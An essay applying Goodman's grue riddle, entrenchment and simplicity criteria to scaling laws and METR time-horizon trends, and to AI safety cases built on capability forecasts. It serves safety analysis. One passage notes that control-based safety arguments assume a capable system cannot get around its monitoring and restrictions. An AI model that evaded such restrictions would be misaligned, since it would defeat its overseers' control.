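# When Regularities in Machine Learning Can Be Projected: Goodman's Riddle, Scaling Laws and Safety Arguments

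## Scaling laws, evaluation trends and the safety arguments that use them

A regularity is a pattern that holds across the cases observed so far, whether or not anyone knows why. For example, a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its developers use more computation to train it, and the test scores of successive AI systems have risen almost as smoothly over several years. Companies plan very expensive training runs partly by the first kind of curve, and safety researchers use both to predict what the next system will be able to do. Philosophers call this kind of inference from observed to unobserved cases projection, and they call a regularity projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect more. Nobody has yet derived the main curves of machine learning from an accepted theory, so people who rely on them are projecting without an explanation of why the curves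 hold.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which a toy model has thousands and a commercial one has billions or more. Training sets these numbers. The model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the actual next token. This process repeats over an enormous amount of text.

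Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, a probability of one quarter would give 1.39, and a probability of one would give zero. Test loss is the loss on text the model never saw in training, so memorising the training text does not lower it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, held back about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens to measure it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, consider test loss the single most important measurement of any machine learning system.

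Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues put it at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens takes about sixty billion billion operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

### Power laws and exponentials

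In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss:

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

On ordinary graph paper these points fall steeply and then flatten out, because the first halving takes 9 units of compute and the last takes 900. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. When both axes are logarithmic, each step in the table moves the same distance right and the same distance down, so the points lie on a straight line. If L = kC^(−α), then log L = log k − α log C, which is a line with slope −α. In this example α is about 0.3.

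A quantity grows exponentially when equal intervals of time multiply it by the same factor, as when it doubles every year. Plotted with a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, exponential growth is a straight line. If h is the quantity at time t, h₀ its value at t = 0 and T the doubling time, then log h = log h₀ + (t/T) log 2. The slope of the line is (log 2)/T, which gives the doubling time.

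Real losses are a little more complicated. The definition of a scaling law in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a floor, a loss that no amount of compute removes. Only the loss above the floor follows a straight line. Adding a floor of 1 to the losses in the table gives 9, 5, 3 and 2, which bend away from a line. The bend is slight at first and grows as the loss nears the floor, so someone who plots only the early points may not notice it.

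### Quantities that someone sets, and dates that nobody sets

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to compute, data or number of parameters. The standard example comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and recorded the test loss of each. When data was plentiful, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. At this rate, halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, or some nine thousand times as many parameters. The same power law fitted models across six powers of ten in size, and the network's internal proportions hardly mattered. Other researchers have since revised the fitted formulas.

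An experimenter can choose every value on the horizontal axis of that plot. Anyone who doubts the line can train another model at an intermediate size, or keep the size fixed and change the data, and check whether the loss matches the formula's prediction.

Loss measures what people care about only indirectly, so developers and outside testers also run evaluations, which test what a system can do, such as fixing a bug in a program. An evaluation trend is how these scores change over successive models, usually plotted against release date. The best-known trend uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

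*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the testing organisation METR, estimated the horizons of leading models released from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days.

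When a newer model is better than an older one, it is because its developers used more compute, found a better algorithm or paid for better data. The release date is a proxy for these causes and for the money and effort behind them, and has no effect of its own. Researchers cannot vary the date while holding the causes fixed, or rerun 2023 to see whether the trend would come out the same. New data points arrive slowly because they depend on companies releasing new models. Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 with which to test whether the trend had sped up.

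Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line and expected a model with a one-month horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. It leaves out any future change in the trend and any gap between the test tasks and real work. They attributed most of their uncertainty to these two sources.

Scaling laws, like evaluation trends, can also fail when projected. Experimenters can run controlled tests only at scales they can afford, and the model whose loss people most want to predict is usually larger than any yet trained. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warn that they may break down beyond current experience. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a future theory,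 say they do not know why test loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that predictions from such regularities usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies both to objects on the ground and to the Moon's orbit.

Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler's laws and Boyle's law were also published before anyone could explain them. Astronomers were right to use Kepler's laws in the meantime. So the lack of an explanation does not by itself disqualify a regularity, and something else must determine which regularities can be projected.

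### Where safety arguments project

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to the most capable AI systems. In that paper, a safety case states an objective, gives arguments that the system meets it, supports them with evidence, and specifies the scope within which all of this holds. The developer must show that the system is safe, because reviewers start by assuming it is unsafe. The paper's sample objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people.

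The simplest way to meet such an objective is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lays out its usual premises. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the system itself might cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier to test than the real thing and are chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the plans on the list. The system must fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it specifically to succeed, and there must be reason to think that this training brings out whatever ability the system has. The red team must also be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people it stands in for. Finally, the system must remain unable to do the tasks throughout deployment,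 even as it learns or as people modify it.

That last premise concerns the future, so no test on the day of release can establish it. After release, users find better prompts and build better scaffolding, the supporting software that lets a model use tools or plan over many steps. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for this with a buffer. The argument has to hold even after a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and once the system uses up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. The evidence for the size of the buffer includes a projection of past trends in how much such improvements add to a system's capabilities. If those trends speed up, the system may become able to do what the safety case says it cannot, months before anyone has planned to check. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it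 would be sufficient for a real system.

Safety cases depend more heavily on projection when they inform earlier decisions. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could also inform the choice of whether to begin a training run. The model does not exist at that point, so any claim about what it will be unable to do is a projection from smaller or older models. A scaling law can predict the model's loss, but predicting a particular dangerous skill from that loss requires a further, doubtful inference because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, specific capabilities sometimes appear abruptly while overall performance improves smoothly.

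Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments and to move to other kinds as systems grew stronger. The next would be arguments that monitoring and restrictions would stop a capable system from doing harm. Those arguments still assume limits on the system's ability to get around the restrictions, so they too can depend on a projection about capability.

### Hume's problem and a narrower one

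Doubt about such inferences is much older than machine learning. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about cases we haven't observed from cases we have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume recognized two types of argument and found that neither could justify such inferences. A demonstrative argument, the kind used in geometry, shows that the opposite of its conclusion is impossible, but it is possible that nature will change its course tomorrow. A probable argument, the kind based on experience, already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to support that assumption is circular. Hume did not dispute that people make these inferences. The difficulty of saying what justifies them is known as the problem of induction.

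Hume's doubt applies equally to all predictions. It counts against tomorrow's sunrise as much as against a forecast based on a doubling time of 207 days, and a regulator who rejected a safety case on Hume's grounds would have to reject the safety case for every bridge as well. For scaling laws and evaluation trends, the question is narrower. If some induction is reasonable, which regularities support it? Ten samples of a pure metal that melt at the same temperature give good reason to expect the same of the eleventh, while ten heads in a row from a coin known to be fair give no reason to expect another head. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the problem of distinguishing good inductions from bad ones the characterization problem. According to the entry, it has no rewarding general answer but does have interesting partial ones. In the twentieth century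 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder with an invented colour word, "grue", which he used to show that one set of observations can fit two conflicting predictions equally well.

A partial answer would be very useful to a developer or regulator assessing a safety case. It has to cover when the argument may rely on a regularity that nobody can explain, and how heavily. It also has to cover what would warn that the regularity is about to fail, early enough for someone to act.

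## Goodman's riddle: why one body of data supports conflicting predictions

Goodman first published his puzzle in 1946, and the best-known version is in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It starts from a seemingly harmless rule called enumerative induction. If every observed A is B, the observations are evidence that all As are B. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so the next one will probably be green too. Emeralds are a poor example because an emerald is by definition a green beryl. Roberts (2014) points this out in *Again With the Grue!* but keeps the example because it is traditional.

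### Two descriptions of the same emeralds

Goodman invented the colour word "grue." Its definition uses a future time t, say the start of 2040. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. The emeralds now in museums are grue because they are green and people have already examined them. An emerald that stays buried until 2041 is grue only if it is blue.

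Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Since all those examinations took place before 2040, those emeralds are also all grue. Enumerative induction supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, because each has the same number of supporting examples and no counterexamples. Yet the two hypotheses conflict about an emerald first dug up in 2041, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

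Collecting more emeralds before 2040 doesn't help, because each new green stone is an instance of both hypotheses. Waiting until t has passed can rule out only the hypothesis that uses that date. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, set t at the start of 2020. Emeralds found since then have still been green, which refutes the 2020 version but leaves the 2040 version as well supported as before. The problem doesn't depend on blue, since anyone can define a similar word using red. Roberts notes that any set of observations contains indefinitely many patterns, which cannot all continue. He concludes that enumerative induction provides no consistent guidance about anything unless we restrict what can be substituted for A and B.

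Dorst reports that Goodman later added that evidence consists of statements. "This emerald is green" and "this emerald is grue" are different statements, although both are true of the same stone. Anyone who asks what the observations support has therefore already chosen how to describe them.

### Laws and accidents

The same difficulty arises without invented words. Goodman contrasted the statement that all copper conducts electricity with the statement that all the men in a certain room are third sons. Both have the form "all As are B", and both could be true. Finding that a few pieces of copper conduct is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct, but finding that a few of the men are third sons is no reason to expect that another man in the room is one. Goodman called a statement lawlike if its instances confirm it, as they do for copper. The statement about the room is accidental and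 can be established only by asking every man there.

Lawlike statements also support counterfactual conditionals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Because "all copper conducts electricity" is lawlike, we can infer that this wooden spoon would have conducted electricity if it had been copper. We can't infer from the accidental truth "all the men in this room are third sons" that your neighbour would have become a third son by walking in. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* covers both counterfactuals and induction, and the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* counts both among his most famous work on the methods of science.

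"All emeralds are grue" fails this test. A green emerald in a museum would still have been green if nobody had examined it before 2040, so it would not have been grue. Frank Jackson later built a test of projectibility on this observation. But this reasoning depends on knowing that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour. People learned that by induction, so someone who doubts which inductions are good can doubt it too.

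Scaling laws support counterfactuals within the range where experimenters can train models. An experimenter can find out what a network's loss would have been with twice as many parameters by training the larger network. For models larger than any yet trained, the counterfactual is the same claim as the prediction it was supposed to support.

### The complaint that grue mentions a date

Most people's first response is that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a date, whereas whether a thing is green depends on how it looks, whatever the year. Philosophers call words like "green" qualitative and words like "grue" positional, and can try to save enumerative induction by allowing only qualitative words. Even if this worked for emeralds, it would be incomplete, because "third son" mentions no date and still does not project.

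Goodman answered by defining a companion word. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. The four cases are:

| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with the words grue and bleen, and had no words for green and blue, would need to mention a date to define green. They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker started with, so it cannot show which words are fit for induction.

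In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) thinks that only this swap was new in Goodman's riddle. People had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. In 1874 the English logician William Stanley Jevons described numerical patterns that persisted and others that failed, and warned that a law could hold without exception up to some point and then suddenly break down. The swap seemed to let Goodman show in advance that no theory of induction could choose between green and grue, because a grue speaker could restate any reason for favouring green as a reason for favouring grue.

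Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein replied to Goodman in 1960 that a painter can represent green things of every date with one pigment, but needs green pigment for grue things before t and blue for those after. As Dorst recounts, Goodman answered that a painter could let black and white cross-hatching stand for grue at every date. Nobody paints that way, but objecting for that reason relies on custom.

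Richard Swinburne asked instead what a person has to know to apply the word "grue". Someone in a sealed room with no calendar can see that a stone is green, but to tell whether it is grue, they also have to find out whether anyone examined it before t. This objection is harder to answer because it concerns what people can do rather than how they define their terms. To restore the symmetry, Goodman's defender has to suppose that grue speakers could see at a glance whether a stone is grue, and nothing we know about human eyes makes that likely.

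Norton's own objection starts from the symmetry between green and grue speakers. To preserve it, grue speakers would have to translate everything connected with colour, including wavelengths of light and the readings of instruments that measure them, and eventually the whole of science. After that, no fact that either side could express would distinguish the two accounts. Norton compares this with Newton's theory of gravity, in which adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere leaves every motion unchanged. "All emeralds are grue" might then be how grue speakers say what we say with "green", and there would be no conflict. If the two hypotheses do conflict, some fact distinguishes them, and a theory of induction may use that fact.

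This seems right about emeralds, because we know a lot about light, minerals and eyes. But Norton concedes that the riddle defeats unrestricted enumerative induction, which uses only the list of instances. Extending a straight line through a set of losses without knowing why they lie on it is uncomfortably close to this kind of induction. A theory of deep learning would have to supply the facts that would rule out a strange continuation.

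### Goodman's solution: entrenchment

Goodman concluded that no feature of words or their meanings separates the projectible ones from the rest, so he turned to how people had used them. A word is entrenched to the extent that people have successfully used it in past projections. People have projected "green" for thousands of years, while "grue" has appeared almost entirely in philosophy papers.

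The rule applies to hypotheses of the form "all As are B" that have at least one positive instance, no negative instances, and some cases still to examine. When two of these conflict, we should project the one whose property is much better entrenched in either the A or the B position and at least as well entrenched in the other. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both qualify, and they conflict. They tie in the A position because both use emerald. Green has a far longer record than grue and so is much better entrenched, which means we should project "all emeralds are green".

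A common objection is that this rule favours long-used words even when others would be better. Which properties people projected first looks like a historical accident, and if our ancestors had talked about grue, the rule would now favour grue. Goodman did not deny this, and described our stock of properties as the result of "chance choices sanctified by habit". Critics find that a weak foundation, especially for science, which often advances by inventing new properties.

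Two features of the rule weaken the objection. Entrenchment attaches to the class of things a word picks out rather than to the word itself, so a newly coined synonym for green would have the same record as green. The rule also compares records only when hypotheses conflict. The time horizon had hardly been projected before Kwa and colleagues did so in 2025, but Goodman's rule would have ruled out their forecast only if a hypothesis in better-established terms contradicted it. The objection still applies when hypotheses about a new property and an old one conflict, because the rule favors the old property even if the new one is better.

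Research on image classifiers, networks that label pictures, gives a reason to take Goodman's riddle seriously. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that a classifier mislabels it, often by changes too small for a person to see. One classifier labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects the riddle with a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks only on adversarial examples and found that the networks did well on new, ordinary photographs. The features that mislead classifiers therefore also project, although people cannot perceive or name them. Buckner thinks this complicates the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply to the riddle, that evolution has shaped us to notice the properties worth projecting. He also warns that such features may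 be artifacts, by-products of the processing that help with prediction, as a lens flare shows where the light was without being part of the scene.

Another objection to entrenchment is that it describes what people do without justifying it. The fact that people have always projected green does not show that they were right to, or that they will be right tomorrow. As Dorst explains, Goodman did not think there was a further question to answer. He compared induction with deduction, where we accept a rule because it yields inferences we accept, and accept an inference because it follows the rules. We adjust rules and inferences to fit each other, and he held that this agreement is the only justification either has. On this view, an accurate and informative description of good inductive practice is all that anyone can provide.

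Dorst also finds in Goodman's reply to Barker and Achinstein an argument that entrenchment is the only available test. Any other test is stated in words that someone could interpret strangely, so it picks out the right properties only if everyone reads it in the customary way. The test then depends on custom, so we may as well appeal to custom directly. Dorst applies this even to a bare list of approved properties, since a reader who took "green" on the list to mean grue would project the wrong property.

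That argument proves more than intended, because it also applies to entrenchment. To count past uses of green, we have to know which class of things people were talking about. Everything that anyone has correctly called green so far is also grue, so past usage fits both classes and doesn't favour green. The rule's past success also can't show that it will keep working. Dorst defines a hypothesis as protoprojectible if it is projectible before a certain date and unprojectible after it. Every hypothesis that entrenchment has correctly picked out so far has been both projectible and protoprojectible. Preferring "projectible" because it is better entrenched would be using the rule to justify itself.

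Entrenchment describes well which hypotheses people take seriously, and it explains why nobody uses grue to make predictions. It is weaker as a reason to trust a prediction. If a regulator asks a developer why a capability forecast is reliable, and the developer replies that people have long extended trend lines like this one, the regulator learns how people make forecasts but very little about the next model.

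### A scaling law built like grue

In the earlier example of a power law, every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss. Suppose the largest training run so far used 1,000 units of compute. We can define a levelling law that matches the power law up to 1,000 units and is flat beyond that, so the loss stays at its 1,000-unit value.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
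| Measured loss | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | none yet | none yet |
| Power law | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Levelling law | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every measured point lies on both curves. Real data would be more scattered than the figures in the table, but both laws would still fit equally well by any measure based on the size of the errors, because they give identical values at every level of compute up to 1,000. For the same reason, training more models at intermediate sizes can't separate them. Holding out the largest run and predicting it from the smaller ones doesn't separate them either, since both laws give the correct loss of 1.

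Bleen also has a counterpart, a reverse law that is flat at 1 up to 1,000 units and then follows the power law, giving 0.5 at 10,000 and 0.25 at 100,000. Someone who treated the levelling law and the reverse law as basic would call the ordinary power law odd because it matches the levelling law up to 1,000 units and then switches to the reverse law, which is the same complaint we make about their laws.

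Entrenchment favors the power law, because scientists have long projected power laws and nobody has projected a law that levels off at exactly 1,000 units. The power law is also favored for a reason that does not depend on past practice. The largest run so far used 1,000 units because that is what its developer could afford. The loss would stop falling at exactly that point only if the limit on what the network can learn happened to match the budget, and we know of nothing that would make them match. This argument still relies on background knowledge, but only on the modest claim that the limit on what a network can learn does not depend on its developer's budget.

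A developer with enough money can also test the levelling law by training a model with 10,000 units, whereas nobody can check the colour of emeralds in 2040 before then. A loss of 0.5 would refute the levelling law but not a new version that levels off at 10,000 units, just as green emeralds in 2020 did not refute the grue hypothesis dated 2040. An experimenter can keep refuting these rival laws one at a time, but there will always be another that levels off just beyond the latest run.

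### Rivals that nobody had to contrive

The analogy with grue is loose in one important way. Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but many sensible people expect scaling curves to bend. A law that levels off at some unknown point beyond the largest run does not require the bend to fall exactly where someone's budget ran out. The curves could also plausibly level off because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero, or because developers run out of good data.

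The most familiar rival to an exponential evaluation trend is an S-curve, which starts out almost exactly like the exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In its standard form, if E is the exponential and K is the ceiling, the S-curve has the value h = E/(1 + E/K). It is therefore below the exponential by the fraction h/K, which is 1% when the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 10% when it is at 10%, and 50% when it is at half.

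An S-curve with a ceiling of one working month, or about 167 hours, fits the time-horizon data about as well as the exponential does. The longest horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured, 110 minutes, is about 1% of that ceiling, so the two curves differ by about 1% at the last data point and by less at every earlier one. Measurements of this kind aren't accurate enough to detect a gap that small. But the curves' predictions are very different. When the exponential reaches one month, around mid-2029, the S-curve gives about two weeks, and it never reaches a month. The conclusion of a safety case that had to hold until 2030 could depend on which curve it used.

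The S-curve is easier to deal with than grue in one respect, because it bends gradually. As horizons approach the ceiling, the data begin to count against the exponential before the two curves are far apart. By contrast, the data can't distinguish the levelling law from its rival until the first run beyond the break.

But the S-curve is harder to dismiss, and Goodman's appeal to entrenchment doesn't help. Ecologists have long used S-curves for populations with limited food, and epidemiologists for outbreaks that run out of people to infect. Exponentials have an equally long history, and neither curve has a much better record, so neither is clearly better entrenched. The same is true of a power law with a floor and one without. Most researchers who face this choice prefer the formula with fewer adjustable numbers because they consider it simpler.

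## Simplicity: choosing among curves that fit equally well

The easiest way to measure a formula's simplicity is to count its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data. An exponential has two, the starting value and the doubling time. An S-curve has a third, the ceiling. A power law has two, or three if it includes a floor.

Extra parameters deserve some suspicion because adding them never makes the best fit worse. An S-curve with an enormous ceiling is nearly identical to an exponential, so the S-curve family always fits at least as well as the exponential family. With enough parameters, a curve can pass through every point, including those that are too high or too low by chance, and it will tend to miss the next one. Statisticians therefore penalize each parameter. Under Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 rule, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the observed data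 more than about 2.7 times as probable. Under Gideon Schwarz's 1978 rule, the required factor is the square root of the number of data points, which is about 3.9 for fifteen points.

An S-curve with a distant ceiling makes the time-horizon data about as probable as an exponential does, so both rules select the exponential. But the margin is small. Schwarz's factor can be read as rough odds, and someone who initially thought the two curves equally plausible would then favour the exponential by about four to one.

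Akaike's argument also covers less than a forecaster needs, because it concerns how well a fitted curve predicts new data gathered in the same way as the old data. METR (2026) ran a similar check when it compared several ways of turning an AI model's test results into a time horizon. The method that gave all models one shared slope, instead of estimating a slope for each, best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, but those tasks were of the same general sort as the rest. A forecast for 2029 extends a curve to dates with no data, which neither Akaike's argument nor METR's check covers.

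### Shorter in which language?

Counting parameters can understate a formula's complexity. Some formulas with a single adjustable number can pass as close as you like to any set of points, because the number's digits can store the data. Description length avoids this problem by counting everything needed to write down a hypothesis, including those digits. In the version that Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s, the complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, "all emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green if someone examines them before 2040 and blue otherwise".

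A grue speaker would write the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue", which is just as short as ours. Scaling laws can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose one law says that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss, and a levelling law matches it up to 1,000 units of compute and is flat afterwards. We can define a run's adjusted loss as its ordinary loss, halved once more for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 1,000 units. The levelling law then becomes "every tenfold increase in compute halves the adjusted loss", which is as short as the power law.

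| Compute | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, loss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Power law, adjusted loss | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Levelling law, loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Levelling law, adjusted loss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Someone who plots adjusted loss can state the levelling law as "every tenfold increase in compute halves the adjusted loss", with two parameters and no break. In terms of adjusted loss, the ordinary power law needs extra parameters.

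Defenders of description length can reply with a theorem that switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount. That amount is the length of a program that translates between the two languages. It hardly matters for a description a million symbols long. But the descriptions of the curves that forecasters compare differ in length by only a few symbols, and a translator can easily be longer than that.

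*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) gives an extreme version of the trick. We can write any theory as equations, move everything to the left-hand side, and call the result Ξ. The theory is then Ξ = 0, which is about as short as a theory can be. We can shorten every rival theory in the same way, so description length no longer distinguishes them. Richard Feynman made much the same point in his physics lectures.

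### Scorzato's reply

Scorzato thinks the trick fails because Ξ = 0 does not preserve what people can measure. He first requires that a single direct measurement give a central value and one unbroken range of error around it. For example, one reading of a room's temperature may be 20 degrees, give or take one, but it can't be "either about 20 or about 30".

Suppose someone first examines a green emerald very close to time t, using a clock that may be slightly off. If we plot the stone's possible colours and examination times, they form one small patch, but if we plot grue and bleen instead of colour, the patch splits in two, because the stone is grue if the examination came just before t and bleen if it came just after. So people measure colour and time directly and work out grue from them. Similarly, if someone finds a drawer of green emeralds in 2045 with no record of when each was first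 examined, they can't tell which are grue.

Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that keep both its logic and the precision of its measurements. This excludes Ξ = 0 for any realistic theory, because we have no reason to expect measurements of Ξ to have unbroken error ranges. On his account, scientists drop a theory when another is at least as simple and accurate, and clearly better in one of these respects. If two theories each fail to fit a different experiment, scientists add the assumptions each needs to explain away its failure, then compare the expanded theories.

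Adjusted loss is a harder case than grue for this account because it doesn't jump at 1,000 units, so a small error in the measured compute still gives one small range of adjusted loss. But adjusted loss is less precise in another way. Anyone who downloads a model can measure its loss, but finding its adjusted loss also requires knowing how much compute the developer used, which developers often keep secret. So the two descriptions are not equivalent in Scorzato's sense, and the break in the levelling law counts as added complexity. This seems to be the right result, and it makes Swinburne's objection that a person needs extra information to apply the word "grue" more precise.

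The reply has weak points. In a later version of the paper, Scorzato accepts that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. A grue speaker could build a device with a colour sensor and an excellent clock that prints "grue" or "bleen", and the split would then affect only stones examined within a tiny fraction of a second of t. The undated emeralds are a stronger example, but they are a problem only because people don't usually record when they first saw a stone. Scorzato acknowledges that this is close to Goodman's appeal to custom. His account still improves on entrenchment in one way, because a simple new theory can beat an old one that needs many corrections.

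More seriously, Scorzato does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He wants to state the rule scientists follow when they choose theories. He considers why their choices succeed to be Hume's problem, which he does not expect anyone to solve. His rule is therefore no more help than entrenchment to a regulator who wants to know whether a forecast will hold. It also leaves many real choices open. If, as with METR's time horizons, an exponential is slightly simpler and an S-curve slightly more accurate, both survive, and he considers both legitimate extrapolations.

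### One series and three doubling times

METR finds each horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks whose length in human time it knows or has estimated. In January 2026, in an update called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of fourteen models. Some of the results, in minutes, are:

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks |
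|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

The original paper's estimate for o3, 110 minutes, falls between the two values here. METR then fitted separate exponentials to the leading models released since 2019, 2023 and 2024, keeping the old estimates for models from before 2023. If the doubling time is T days, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year. The last column extends each trend by one year from the 320 minutes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

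| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon one year on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 91 hours |

All three forecasts assume exponential growth, but they differ by almost a factor of five. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days rather than 131 since 2023, and 109 days rather than 89 since 2024.

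A single exponential from 2019 onwards is the simplest hypothesis by parameter count, with two. An exponential that speeds up at some date has four, because it also needs the date of the change and a second doubling time. The single exponential fits well, although METR noted that it fits the new estimates slightly less well than the old ones. A forecaster who wanted the fewest parameters would therefore have chosen the single exponential, which doubles every 196 days, and expected a horizon of about 19 hours in late 2026.

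Growth has been faster than that. On 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current estimates, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Starting from 320 minutes, a horizon would reach 16 hours in about ten months if it doubled every 196 days, about seven months if it doubled every 131 days, and less than five months if it doubled every 89 days. METR measured a model at that level in less than six months, so only the 89-day trend was fast enough.

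That comparison depends heavily on its starting point. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the forecast with the fewest parameters now looks too low.

### Four shapes with the same past

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more systematic comparison. It borrows a method from educational testing and treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on how long people need for it, plus a random amount, because two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. The post estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the path of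 ability over time in one calculation, whereas METR first estimates the horizons and then fits a trend to them.

The post models ability over time with four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. Ability behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so the straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon and the quadratic to growth whose rate keeps rising. All four fit the data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) almost equally well. They have very similar scores for predicting left-out data, and for each the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) is about 0.067.

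In the post, the curves give very different forecasts of when the horizon will reach 125 years, a threshold that some forecasters use for the automation of coding. The 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. The curve that levels off almost never reaches even one month.

The analysis is Bayesian, so its conclusions combine the data with a prior, which is how plausible someone finds each hypothesis before seeing the data. If four hypotheses make the data equally probable, the data don't change their relative plausibility. A prior based on simplicity would favour the straight line, but Scorzato's objection applies here too, because such a prior depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

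Preferring the straight line is also not a cautious choice. It counts the extra parameter against both the quadratic, in which dangerous capabilities arrive soonest, and the curve that levels off, in which they never arrive. A safety argument needs a better reason than an extra parameter to dismiss the quadratic.

### An S-curve fitted in minutes

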